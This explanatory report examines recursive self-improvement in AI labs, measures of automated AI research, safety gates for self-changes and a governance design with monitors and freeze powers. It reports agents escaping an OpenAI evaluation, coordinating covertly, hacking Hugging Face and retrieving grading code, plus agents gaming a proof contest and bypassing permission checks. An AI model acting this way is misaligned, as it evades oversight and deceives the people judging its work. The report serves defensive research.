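# Building safety checks, governance and public benefit into the development of self-improving AI

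## How AI development became a loop, and how much of it is automated

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve the systems or methods that produce the next AI systems, which then do the same. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The name came later, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it.

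Self-improving AI remained theoretical for decades. It has since become partly engineering, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. Language models now revise their own outputs, train on data they generated themselves, and find algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure for developing AI.

A modern version of Good's argument is based on the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These AI systems would help build better successors, which would increase the effective workforce again. The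 process could slow because each further improvement may take more effort than the last and some tasks may be hard to automate. GovAI thinks the feedback could overcome both obstacles, but calls its evidence preliminary.

### One turn of the loop

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, describes most AI research as a laborious search for small gains, such as tweaks to a model's architecture, better training data and faster software. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated that these gains combine to about fourfold a year for a single company, meaning that the same computing power yields a model four times better than it otherwise would.

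The search runs as a cycle called the development loop. First, a researcher or an agent proposes a change, such as a new way of ordering the training data. An agent is a model with tools that can run code, read the results and carry on working. An agent then writes the code for the change and evaluates it, for example by training one small model with the change and one without, and comparing their scores. A person or an automated reviewer decides whether to keep the change, and if it is kept, it goes into the company's shared codebase. After many such rounds, the company uses a large amount of computing power to train a successor model with all the kept changes. The company then starts using the successor for its own work, which is called internal deployment and can start well before the public gets access. The successor takes over coding and testing from its predecessor, so a more capable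 model does this work in the next cycle.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale test of the middle steps. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. They are useful mainly for comparing models on the same task.

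Implementing and testing ideas were the first parts of the loop to be automated. People still make most of the decisions about what to try, which results to trust, when to give up on an approach and whether to commit computing power to a successor.

### Assisted coding, supervised research and the closed loop

People use the term RSI for very different arrangements. In AI-assisted coding, a person decides what to build and the model writes some or all of the code. In AI-led research under supervision, a person supplies a goal, and the model works out the method, runs the experiments and reports back. In a closed loop, AI systems propose, implement, evaluate and integrate changes to themselves or their successors with no person involved. The closed loop is full RSI, and both Anthropic and Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, reserve the term for it.

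Chen and colleagues classify self-improvement by who validates the changes. A human "in the loop" reviews each change. A human "on the loop" relies on an automatic signal, such as a test suite, to validate changes, but audits the outcomes and controls deployment. In a closed loop, no human reviews anything. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI, which matters a lot for safety. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard, so it tends to stabilize and people can measure it. Open-ended RSI also changes the standard, leaving no external way to check whether the changes are still improvements. Nearly all of the papers in their survey describe bounded refinement with a human on the loop. They concede that they can see industrial practice, where the most advanced work happens, only through what companies publish.

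An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is an example of supervised research at its most autonomous. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

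In 2026, AI-assisted coding is nearly universal at the leading developers, AI-led research is a large and fast-growing minority of the work, and nobody reports a closed loop. Anthropic writes of full RSI that "we are not there yet". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's account, people still choose what to work on and which results to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system, so its research is not autonomous today. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

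### What the published figures count

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an undercount, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automated tools. But it only measures who typed the code, so a line that a person specified and reviewed counts the same as one that Claude thought of.

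Output per person has the opposite bias. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. There is good reason to discount such self-reports. *June August 2025 progress report*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Much better tools have since replaced those of early 2025, so the 19% figure is less relevant today than the finding that developers misjudged their own speed.

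Anthropic's later index, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, more directly estimates how much AI research and development AI itself performs. It found that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026. GovAI describes this as work done "with only high-level supervision" and gives the figure five months earlier as 1%. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.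 More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it reached full autonomy.

The 26 per cent figure is therefore a share of kinds of work, as judged by the model whose contribution is being measured. It would help to know how often human graders agree with the Claude evaluator. Bias could explain the level more easily than the growth, since the evaluator would have had to become much more biased in half a year to produce that growth.

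OpenAI measures agent use in agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Ginns and colleagues report that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months of 2026. They take the figure from a November follow-up to OpenAI's September report; both are titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Popular AI (2026) stresses in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the unit does not measure discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends all night on a dead end logs more than one workday. OpenAI itself lists agent usage among the inputs to research.

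Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They do far better at monitoring training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of these figures shows whether models are improving faster. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates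 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the company's scores on the index have climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

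The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its earlier models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. It also had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it from the public version.

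METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling of the pace to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts at about that point, so the new acceleration appears to come on top of the old one.

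A doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, for example, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old pace for total growth to double. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, it would have to run at 2.5 times its old pace. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 times.

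Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and a different weighting would change the result a lot. The calculation does explain how people inside a company can feel a tenfold change while benchmarks show a twofold one. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

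### Does the evidence support the name?

Salvaggio thinks none of this justifies the term RSI. The benchmarks behind such estimates consist of problems with automatically checkable answers, and developers now train models specifically on problems of that kind. Models therefore get better at checkable tasks such as coding, but not necessarily at everything else a system would need to improve itself. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Today's agents are many copies of one trained model, and a loop that feeds on its own output without fresh variety tends to converge.

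Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave agents the questions behind papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, then had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and noticing that an approach had failed.

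Anthropic's data partly support this. The company collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another Claude judged both sets.

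The objection seems right about full RSI. It is much weaker against the claim that supervised automation is speeding up development, which can be true even if models lack good research taste. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are already good at that. The case for putting checks inside the loop rests mainly on supervised automation, which is already happening.

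### What the loop does to ordinary safety rules

Ginns and colleagues argue that safety regulation in nuclear power, aviation and finance assumes that people can understand the work, that it moves at a pace they can follow, and that someone is accountable for it. They hold that RSI undermines all three assumptions. These assumptions are already under strain, even with people still in charge.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, but people usually understand code less well when they did not write it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

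Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, IT之家 reports. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

Automation also makes responsibility harder to trace. When one model writes a change, another reviews it and a third grades the result, the engineer who approves it is vouching for work that perhaps nobody has read closely. The company is still answerable in a general way, but an investigator trying to establish who made a particular decision, and why, may find that no person made it.

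Rules that apply only when a product reaches the public can also come too late, since much of what they are meant to prevent could happen earlier. A model in internal deployment already runs code on the company's systems, so if it behaves badly there, a pre-release test may happen only after the damage is done. Public releases also give outsiders an incomplete picture of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

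By the time a company offers a model for release, that model may have spent months writing code and running experiments for its successor. A regulator who blocks the release keeps the model from the public, but the model's contributions stay in the codebase, and the company can keep using it to build the next one. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

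## Testing each change before it is kept

If a model's faults can pass into the successors it helps to build, one place to catch them is the step that decides whether to keep a change. The most direct proposal is to add an automatic test at that step for every change the system makes to itself, whether to a prompt, a tool or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A change that fails is kept out of the system, so later changes don't build on it.

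Self-improving systems already test changes before keeping them, but mostly to check performance. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a study of acceptance rules, found that most rules keep a revision when it raises an average score. An average can rise while safety falls, even when no one is attacking the system.

### Safety loss without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model work through software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The model's weights never changed. At the start, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given its saved strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

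Self-training, in which a model learns from data it generated, did similar damage more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training and found a clear downward trend in their safety. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers one possible explanation. Safety training may affect only a small part of what a model can adjust, and further training easily disturbs that part, so safety wears away faster than skill. The survey also cites evidence that small losses can build up to a tipping point, after which safe behaviour collapses. If that is right, developers who wait for visible trouble will act too late.

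### ReSI, a gate for safety updates

*ReSI* (recursive safety improvement; Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to safety itself. Automated attackers first try to get harmful answers from the current model, and the system saves every attack that works. It then runs short training trials that pair different sets of attacks with different training methods. At most, the two best pairings go on to full-scale training, with a few adjustments if the result falls short. A language model, GPT-4o, helps choose the pairings, while fixed software runs the training and determines which changes are accepted.

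That decision uses a Pareto gate. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes something better without making anything else worse. A Pareto gate accepts a change only if it improves one measure while the others hold steady, here within a small tolerance. A retrained model must meet three conditions:

- Attacks succeed less often against it than against the *current* model.
- The share of harmless requests it fully answers is at most 3 percentage points below the *original* model's.
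- Its instruction-following score is at most 3 percentage points below the *original* model's.

Without the second condition, a model could look safer simply by refusing more requests. ReSI keeps the passing candidate with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

In one recorded round, a retrained Qwen model scored 92% on instruction following, compared with 98% for the original, so the gate rejected it. Further training with a different method brought the score back to 96% and cut the success rate of one difficult attack from 26% to 4%. ReSI accepted that version.

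Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. WildJailbreak, in the table below, is a collection of harmful requests similar to those used in training. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and GPQA-Diamond tests scientific reasoning.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attack success | X-Teaming attack success | GPQA-Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
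| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 83.84% → 86.87% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 71.21% → 66.16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 87.37% → 88.38% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 72.22% → 73.74% |

The X-Teaming result is the most convincing, because neither the training nor the gate used that attack. The attack's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, compared with 56.69% for the best of four leading commercial and open models. On H-CoT, another attack absent from training, success fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. This is weaker evidence, because the gate had used some of the same H-CoT requests to choose between candidates. The scoring was also lenient, since an attack counted as successful only if the model complied fully. An answer with some clearly prohibited content could still count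 as a successful defence.

Ministral lost five points on GPQA-Diamond and about three on a general knowledge test. The gate could not prevent this because it has no condition on reasoning or knowledge. Its samples are also small. With 50 harmless requests, each one is worth two points, so the tolerance allows just one extra refusal. If a model answers 96% of such requests overall, its score would typically vary by nearly three points between random samples of 50. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison only once.

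### Measuring drift from the starting point

ReSI tests a finished candidate, while *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model for gradual change as it revises its work. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempts a task, receives feedback and tries again, up to 20 times. The model's weights stay the same, so this is self-improvement only in a weak sense.

After each attempt, the system computes a Goal Drift Index. The index is a weighted sum of four measures of how far the answers have moved from the starting point:

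Drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning term compares numerical representations of the first and latest answers. The distribution term measures how the spread of recent answers has shifted, the structure term covers features such as length and layout, and the vocabulary term covers word choice. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small calibration run in which people had labelled cases of drift. Because the comparison is always with the starting point, a large total change shows up even when it builds up in small steps.

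The system also checks each answer against explicit constraints, such as valid Python code or no invented facts. The penalty for breaking one goes into the next prompt, which lists the violations and asks the model to fix them, giving ethical violations more attention than formatting errors. The process stops at the first of five events:

- Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
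- The drift index passes its threshold.
- The estimated risk of falling back from the best result so far grows too high.
- An answer meets none of its constraints.
- The model reaches the cycle limit.

Across 189 tasks, average quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on code and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness. The code and mathematics tasks produced no constraint violations, while the 63 truthfulness tasks produced 170, including 91 fabrications. Average drift on the truthfulness tasks was 0.354, well below the threshold, so the index seems to have given little warning of the fabrications. A false answer can stay close to its starting point, and correcting an error can move an answer a long way from it.

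Sahoo and colleagues argue that an unmonitored loop would probably drift more, but they did not run one, so the experiment cannot show how much the safeguards helped. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. The design is worth borrowing from, but there is little evidence that it works.

### Versions, histories and descendants

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. A model later trained on that agent's work may learn the trick too. A safety test that examines only one moment would miss the difference between the two agents.

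Gong and colleagues therefore judge safety at four levels:

- A **state** is one version of the system, tested in the ordinary way.
- An **accepted update** is the step from one version to the next. Evaluators measure the change in risk by giving both versions the same test under the same conditions.
- A **trajectory** is the whole sequence of versions. It can reveal slow decline, delayed failures and faults that return after a repair.
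- A **lineage** is the family tree of everything derived from a version, including saved skills, training data and successor models.

Hamm and Zhang's experiments show why intermediate versions need testing. They had a small language model repeatedly rewrite one prompt that served six kinds of task, and treated every accepted prompt as one that users would receive. When the rule for accepting a rewrite checked only the average score, the score on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one run the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so a test of only the final prompt would have missed it. Even a temporary loss of safety could do harm if a model is in internal deployment.

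Gong and colleagues also set out rules for handling updates. The developer first fixes what the system may change, so a coding agent might write new skills but not edit its security tests or widen its own permissions. Each proposed change stays in a separate copy of the system until it has passed its tests. Passing does not by itself authorise the change, because whoever proposes an update should not also approve it. Changes to the tests or to the approval procedure need the strictest separation, with approval from an authority that the change cannot alter or replace. (Whether that authority should be a person is a separate question.)

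Every accepted update then needs a record of where it came from, the evidence for it, who or what verified it, any new permissions, and what later depends on it. Without it, a developer who finds a fault cannot tell how far the fault has spread. In the coding example, deleting the saved skill would not fix a model already trained on it. The developer would have to trace everything derived from the skill, isolate or retest it, and check that the fault does not return when the loop resumes.

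Rollback means returning to an earlier saved version, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving one at every cycle. Rollback is cleaner than a repair when the fault lies in a model's weights, where its effects may be spread too widely to remove one by one. But it discards every good change made since that version, and it cannot undo anything the system has already done in the outside world.

The framework is a set of concepts and procedures, and Gong and colleagues have not tested it as a whole. They also have not solved the hard problem that two updates may each pass their tests and still be unsafe together.

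### How small errors add up

Even a very good gate lets some faulty changes through. Suppose each accepted change has an independent 0.5% chance of hiding a serious fault. The chance that 200 changes are all sound is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one serious fault. Reducing that to 5% would require lowering the chance of a serious fault in each change to about 1 in 3,900.

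Assuming that faults get through independently is a simplification. If the same blind spot lets several through, the chance of at least one fault is lower for the same average error rate, but faults tend to occur in groups.

One remedy is an error budget for the whole run. The gate might allow a 1% chance of error on the first change, 0.5% on the next, 0.25% on the one after, and so on. The total chance of error stays below 2% however many changes follow. *SGM* (2025), a proposal for statistically controlled self-modification, relies on this principle. But each new change needs stronger evidence than the last.

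*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds. The simplest gate kept any update that scored higher on a validation sample. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted did not improve the agent's performance on fresh questions. Two strict gates limited the chance of wrongly accepting even one update in a whole run. One accepted nothing, and the other accepted three updates across all its runs.

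Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the share of accepted updates that are harmful. It cut that share from 45.59% to 2.78%, and its average final gain was slightly higher than the simple gate's, at 24.8 points against 23.6. The mathematical guarantee is much looser. With the settings they used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will lower performance by ten points or more. That limit may be tolerable for question answering, but it would not be for a fault that could do serious damage by getting through once.

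Small losses can also add up even when the gate works correctly. Suppose the rule allows each version to lose up to 1% of its predecessor's safety score. After 50 passing versions, the score could be down to about 60% of the original (0.99^50). If the rule instead compares each version with the original, and measurement is accurate, no passing version can score below 99% of the original.

Hamm and Zhang prove a general form of this, in which the permitted loss is a fixed number of points. Losses can accumulate over a run if each change is compared with the previous version, whereas comparing with a fixed starting point limits the total loss to the permitted loss plus twice the measurement error, however many changes the system accepts. In simulations where improving one skill often damaged another, some skill fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20–58% of runs that used the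 previous version for comparison, and in under 1% of runs that used the starting point.

Medical regulators faced the problem earlier, when considering how to approve software that keeps learning after it reaches hospitals. They call the gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that had no guaranteed error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that rules that control the error rate can lose that guarantee when the data change over time.

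ReSI mostly avoids this problem because it compares helpfulness and instruction following with the original model. The exception is attack success on WildJailbreak. Once it falls below 5%, the gate measures safety gains on the harder H-CoT requests instead, and allows WildJailbreak attack success to rise by up to two points relative to the current model rather than the original. ReSI runs for at most three rounds, so the rise could total six points at most. A longer loop would also need a fixed limit on WildJailbreak attack success.

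If changes are compared with a fixed starting point, a system could improve a great deal and then lose all of that improvement without breaking the rule. Comparing with the best level reached so far prevents this but makes progress harder. In Hamm and Zhang's prompt experiment, the average score rose by 44 points under a simple "keep if better" rule, by 37 when no skill could fall far below its starting level, and by 34 when none could fall far below its best level so far.

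### A test the system cannot change

All of these guarantees assume that the system cannot tamper with the test. In SGM, a protected layer holds the evaluator, controls access to the test data and tracks the error budget. No proposed change may rewrite or bypass this layer, and restarting the system must not reset the error budget. A change to the layer itself must be justified separately, because passing under the old rule does not show that the new rule is sound.

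When a system judges its own changes, it can fall into what Chen and colleagues call a "self-confirming loop". The part that proposes changes and the part that judges them share the same blind spots, so the loop rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about. They also cite an experiment in which models criticised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rephrasing themselves. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new information again.

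A fixed test has the opposite problem. It becomes less reliable over time, partly because information about it leaks. Even if the system never sees the questions, each accept or reject decision reveals a little about what scores well. Hamm and Zhang found that a test with ten questions per skill overstated the system's true gain by 6.8 points when the model proposing changes could see the questions, and by 4.6 points when it could not. With 40 questions per skill, the overstatement was too small to distinguish from zero. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) recommends revealing only the decisions and setting an error budget that covers every possible sequence of them.

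A test can stop measuring what matters, and larger samples or tighter secrecy do not fix this. Once a model passes almost everything, the test cannot detect further gains, so ReSI switches to harder attacks. A more capable system may also find ways to misbehave that nobody thought to test, or act differently when it recognises an evaluation. Some losses do not show up in any score. Hamm and Zhang point out that if several safeguards protect against the same failure, a change can remove one without altering the result.

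Developers have to update the test without letting the system decide what counts as passing. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping the old test for comparison while adding new ones, and running the new tests on saved earlier versions as well. If an old version also fails a new test, the latest change did not cause the weakness. This comparison is another reason to keep a full set of past versions. Gong and colleagues leave open how independent the people or models writing the new tests need to be.

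### From small systems to frontier training

The arithmetic of accumulating error applies to systems of any size. Hamm and Zhang's proofs also hold regardless of how the system generates its changes, provided the test is fixed and its questions are independent. The measured benefits are much less certain to carry over to other systems. Hamm and Zhang's language-model experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model editing a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues changed the software around a model without retraining it. ReSI retrained its models, but with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and for at most three accepted rounds.

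A full training run for a frontier successor is too expensive to repeat for each change, so a company has to test most changes on smaller models or in shorter runs, and the results may not hold at full scale. In a small example from ReSI, a short trial gave too favourable a picture of one recipe. The success rate of H-CoT attacks fell to 16% in the trial but was 26% after expanded training. The mix of training data and the number of training steps had also changed, so scale may not be the cause.

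Gathering enough evidence to judge a change also takes many test questions. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, the version with full statistical guarantees accepted one edit in 18,000 runs when it had 100 test questions per skill. With 20,000 questions per skill, it recovered 77–86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement, depending on how much the skills conflicted. Testing on that scale is practical with short questions that a program can mark, but it would take a great deal of time and computing power with research tasks that each take an agent hours or days.

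Testing each change before it is kept therefore looks most practical for changes that are frequent and take few resources, such as edits to an agent's prompts, tools and memory, or small rounds of safety training. Those changes matter, because saved notes alone caused the drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%. Developers also need to test a successor model as a whole, since its parts may have passed separately but never been tested together.

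## Who approves changes and who can stop a run

Testing a change has no effect unless someone must act on the result. Gong and colleagues' rule is that whoever proposes an update should not also approve it. The rule doesn't specify who should approve it, or who may halt work already under way. An incident in July 2026 shows why the power to halt matters.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) describes how the agents coordinated without authorisation, exchanging tens of thousands of messages that often spelled out their reasoning. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700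 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). This matters a lot for the development loop because companies use evaluation scores to decide which changes to keep. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

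The messages made it possible to explain the attack afterwards. To stop an attack in progress, someone or something has to read the messages as they are written and have the authority to halt the work immediately. The halt also has to reach every agent, because pausing one of the 700 would have left the rest running.

People may have very little time to stop a run. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people read the complaints only when it was over.

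### Following one change through the structure

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed a governance structure that divides up the authority to approve changes and stop runs. Ginns and colleagues, who set it out in December 2026, believe it is the first practical, integrated system for managing RSI under human oversight. It exists only as a design, so an imagined example is the easiest way to show how it would work.

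Suppose a research model proposes a new way to filter training data that might make its successor better at long tasks. Before the project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect the model to take into risk tiers. Training a few small models on filtered data is routine, because the researchers can delete those models and carry on. Changing how the company trains the successor belongs in a higher tier.

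The model works in a sandbox, a controlled computing environment, and can act on the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary digital infrastructure, not an AI model, so persuasion has no effect on it. It allows only operations that people have approved in advance, records each one and can stop the work at any moment. The model therefore cannot propose one action and run another, or ignore an order to halt.

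During the small experiments, a monitoring model from the same company checks all actions before they take effect. A second monitor, from a different AI company, checks a sample of them. No person has to approve each step, so routine work can go at full speed.

If the filter works well, the model may propose using it to train the successor. That would be hard to reverse, because the filter would affect the successor's weights and whatever the successor later helped to build. The proposal now needs a written case, approved by both people and the second monitor. Changes to the evaluations used to judge the successor need the same written case and approvals.

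Gong and colleagues name four things to weigh before accepting a lasting change: how much it modifies, the evidence that it is safe, who has authorised it, and whether the developer can recover if it goes wrong. These would make a sensible outline for the written case. For the filter, the case could list the kinds of data it removes, compare safety results for small models trained with and without it, and name the saved version the company would return to.

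There is good reason to put training and evaluation in the highest tier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes ordinary improvements from changes to the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and installs them, and examines whether people can review and correct both. A later test may limit the damage from a faulty improvement by catching it, but a faulty evaluation can let through many bad changes while all its results look normal.

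Even after people have approved the filter, a person must sign off again before the company can create the successor or promote it, so a person can stop the process between one generation and the next. The gateway writes every action to a tamper-evident record, in which later edits leave a trace. A copy goes outside the company, so an investigator could follow the filter from the first experiment to the finished model without relying on the model's own reports.

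### Who can freeze a run and who can release it

The structure splits authority as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Sorting expected actions into risk tiers | Human researchers, before the project starts |
| Allowing a routine action | The developer's own monitor, with the other company's monitor checking a sample |
| Approving a change that is hard to reverse | People who have read a written case, together with the other company's monitor |
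| Freezing a run | Any monitoring system, on its own judgement |
| Releasing a frozen run | A person on the external review panel |
| Creating or promoting a successor | A person, every time |

Stopping a run is deliberately much easier than restarting it. An unnecessary freeze wastes time and computing power, while a mistaken release could do irreversible damage. A freeze must also happen at machine speed to be useful, whereas a release can wait for someone to investigate the cause. Nobody inside the company can lift a freeze, which is sensible because a manager who is losing expensive computing time has a reason to believe the alarm is false.

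The two monitors have different weaknesses. Ginns and colleagues want one to come from the same developer as the research model, because they think only a model about as capable can check everything the research model does. But that monitor and the research model may share blind spots or collude. The other monitor, from a different company, reduces that danger and reports to the external panel instead of the developer. The panel reports to a new government body and can do so without going through the company's board. Further layers include a supervisory monitor, internal and external auditors, an escalation team and protection for whistleblowers.

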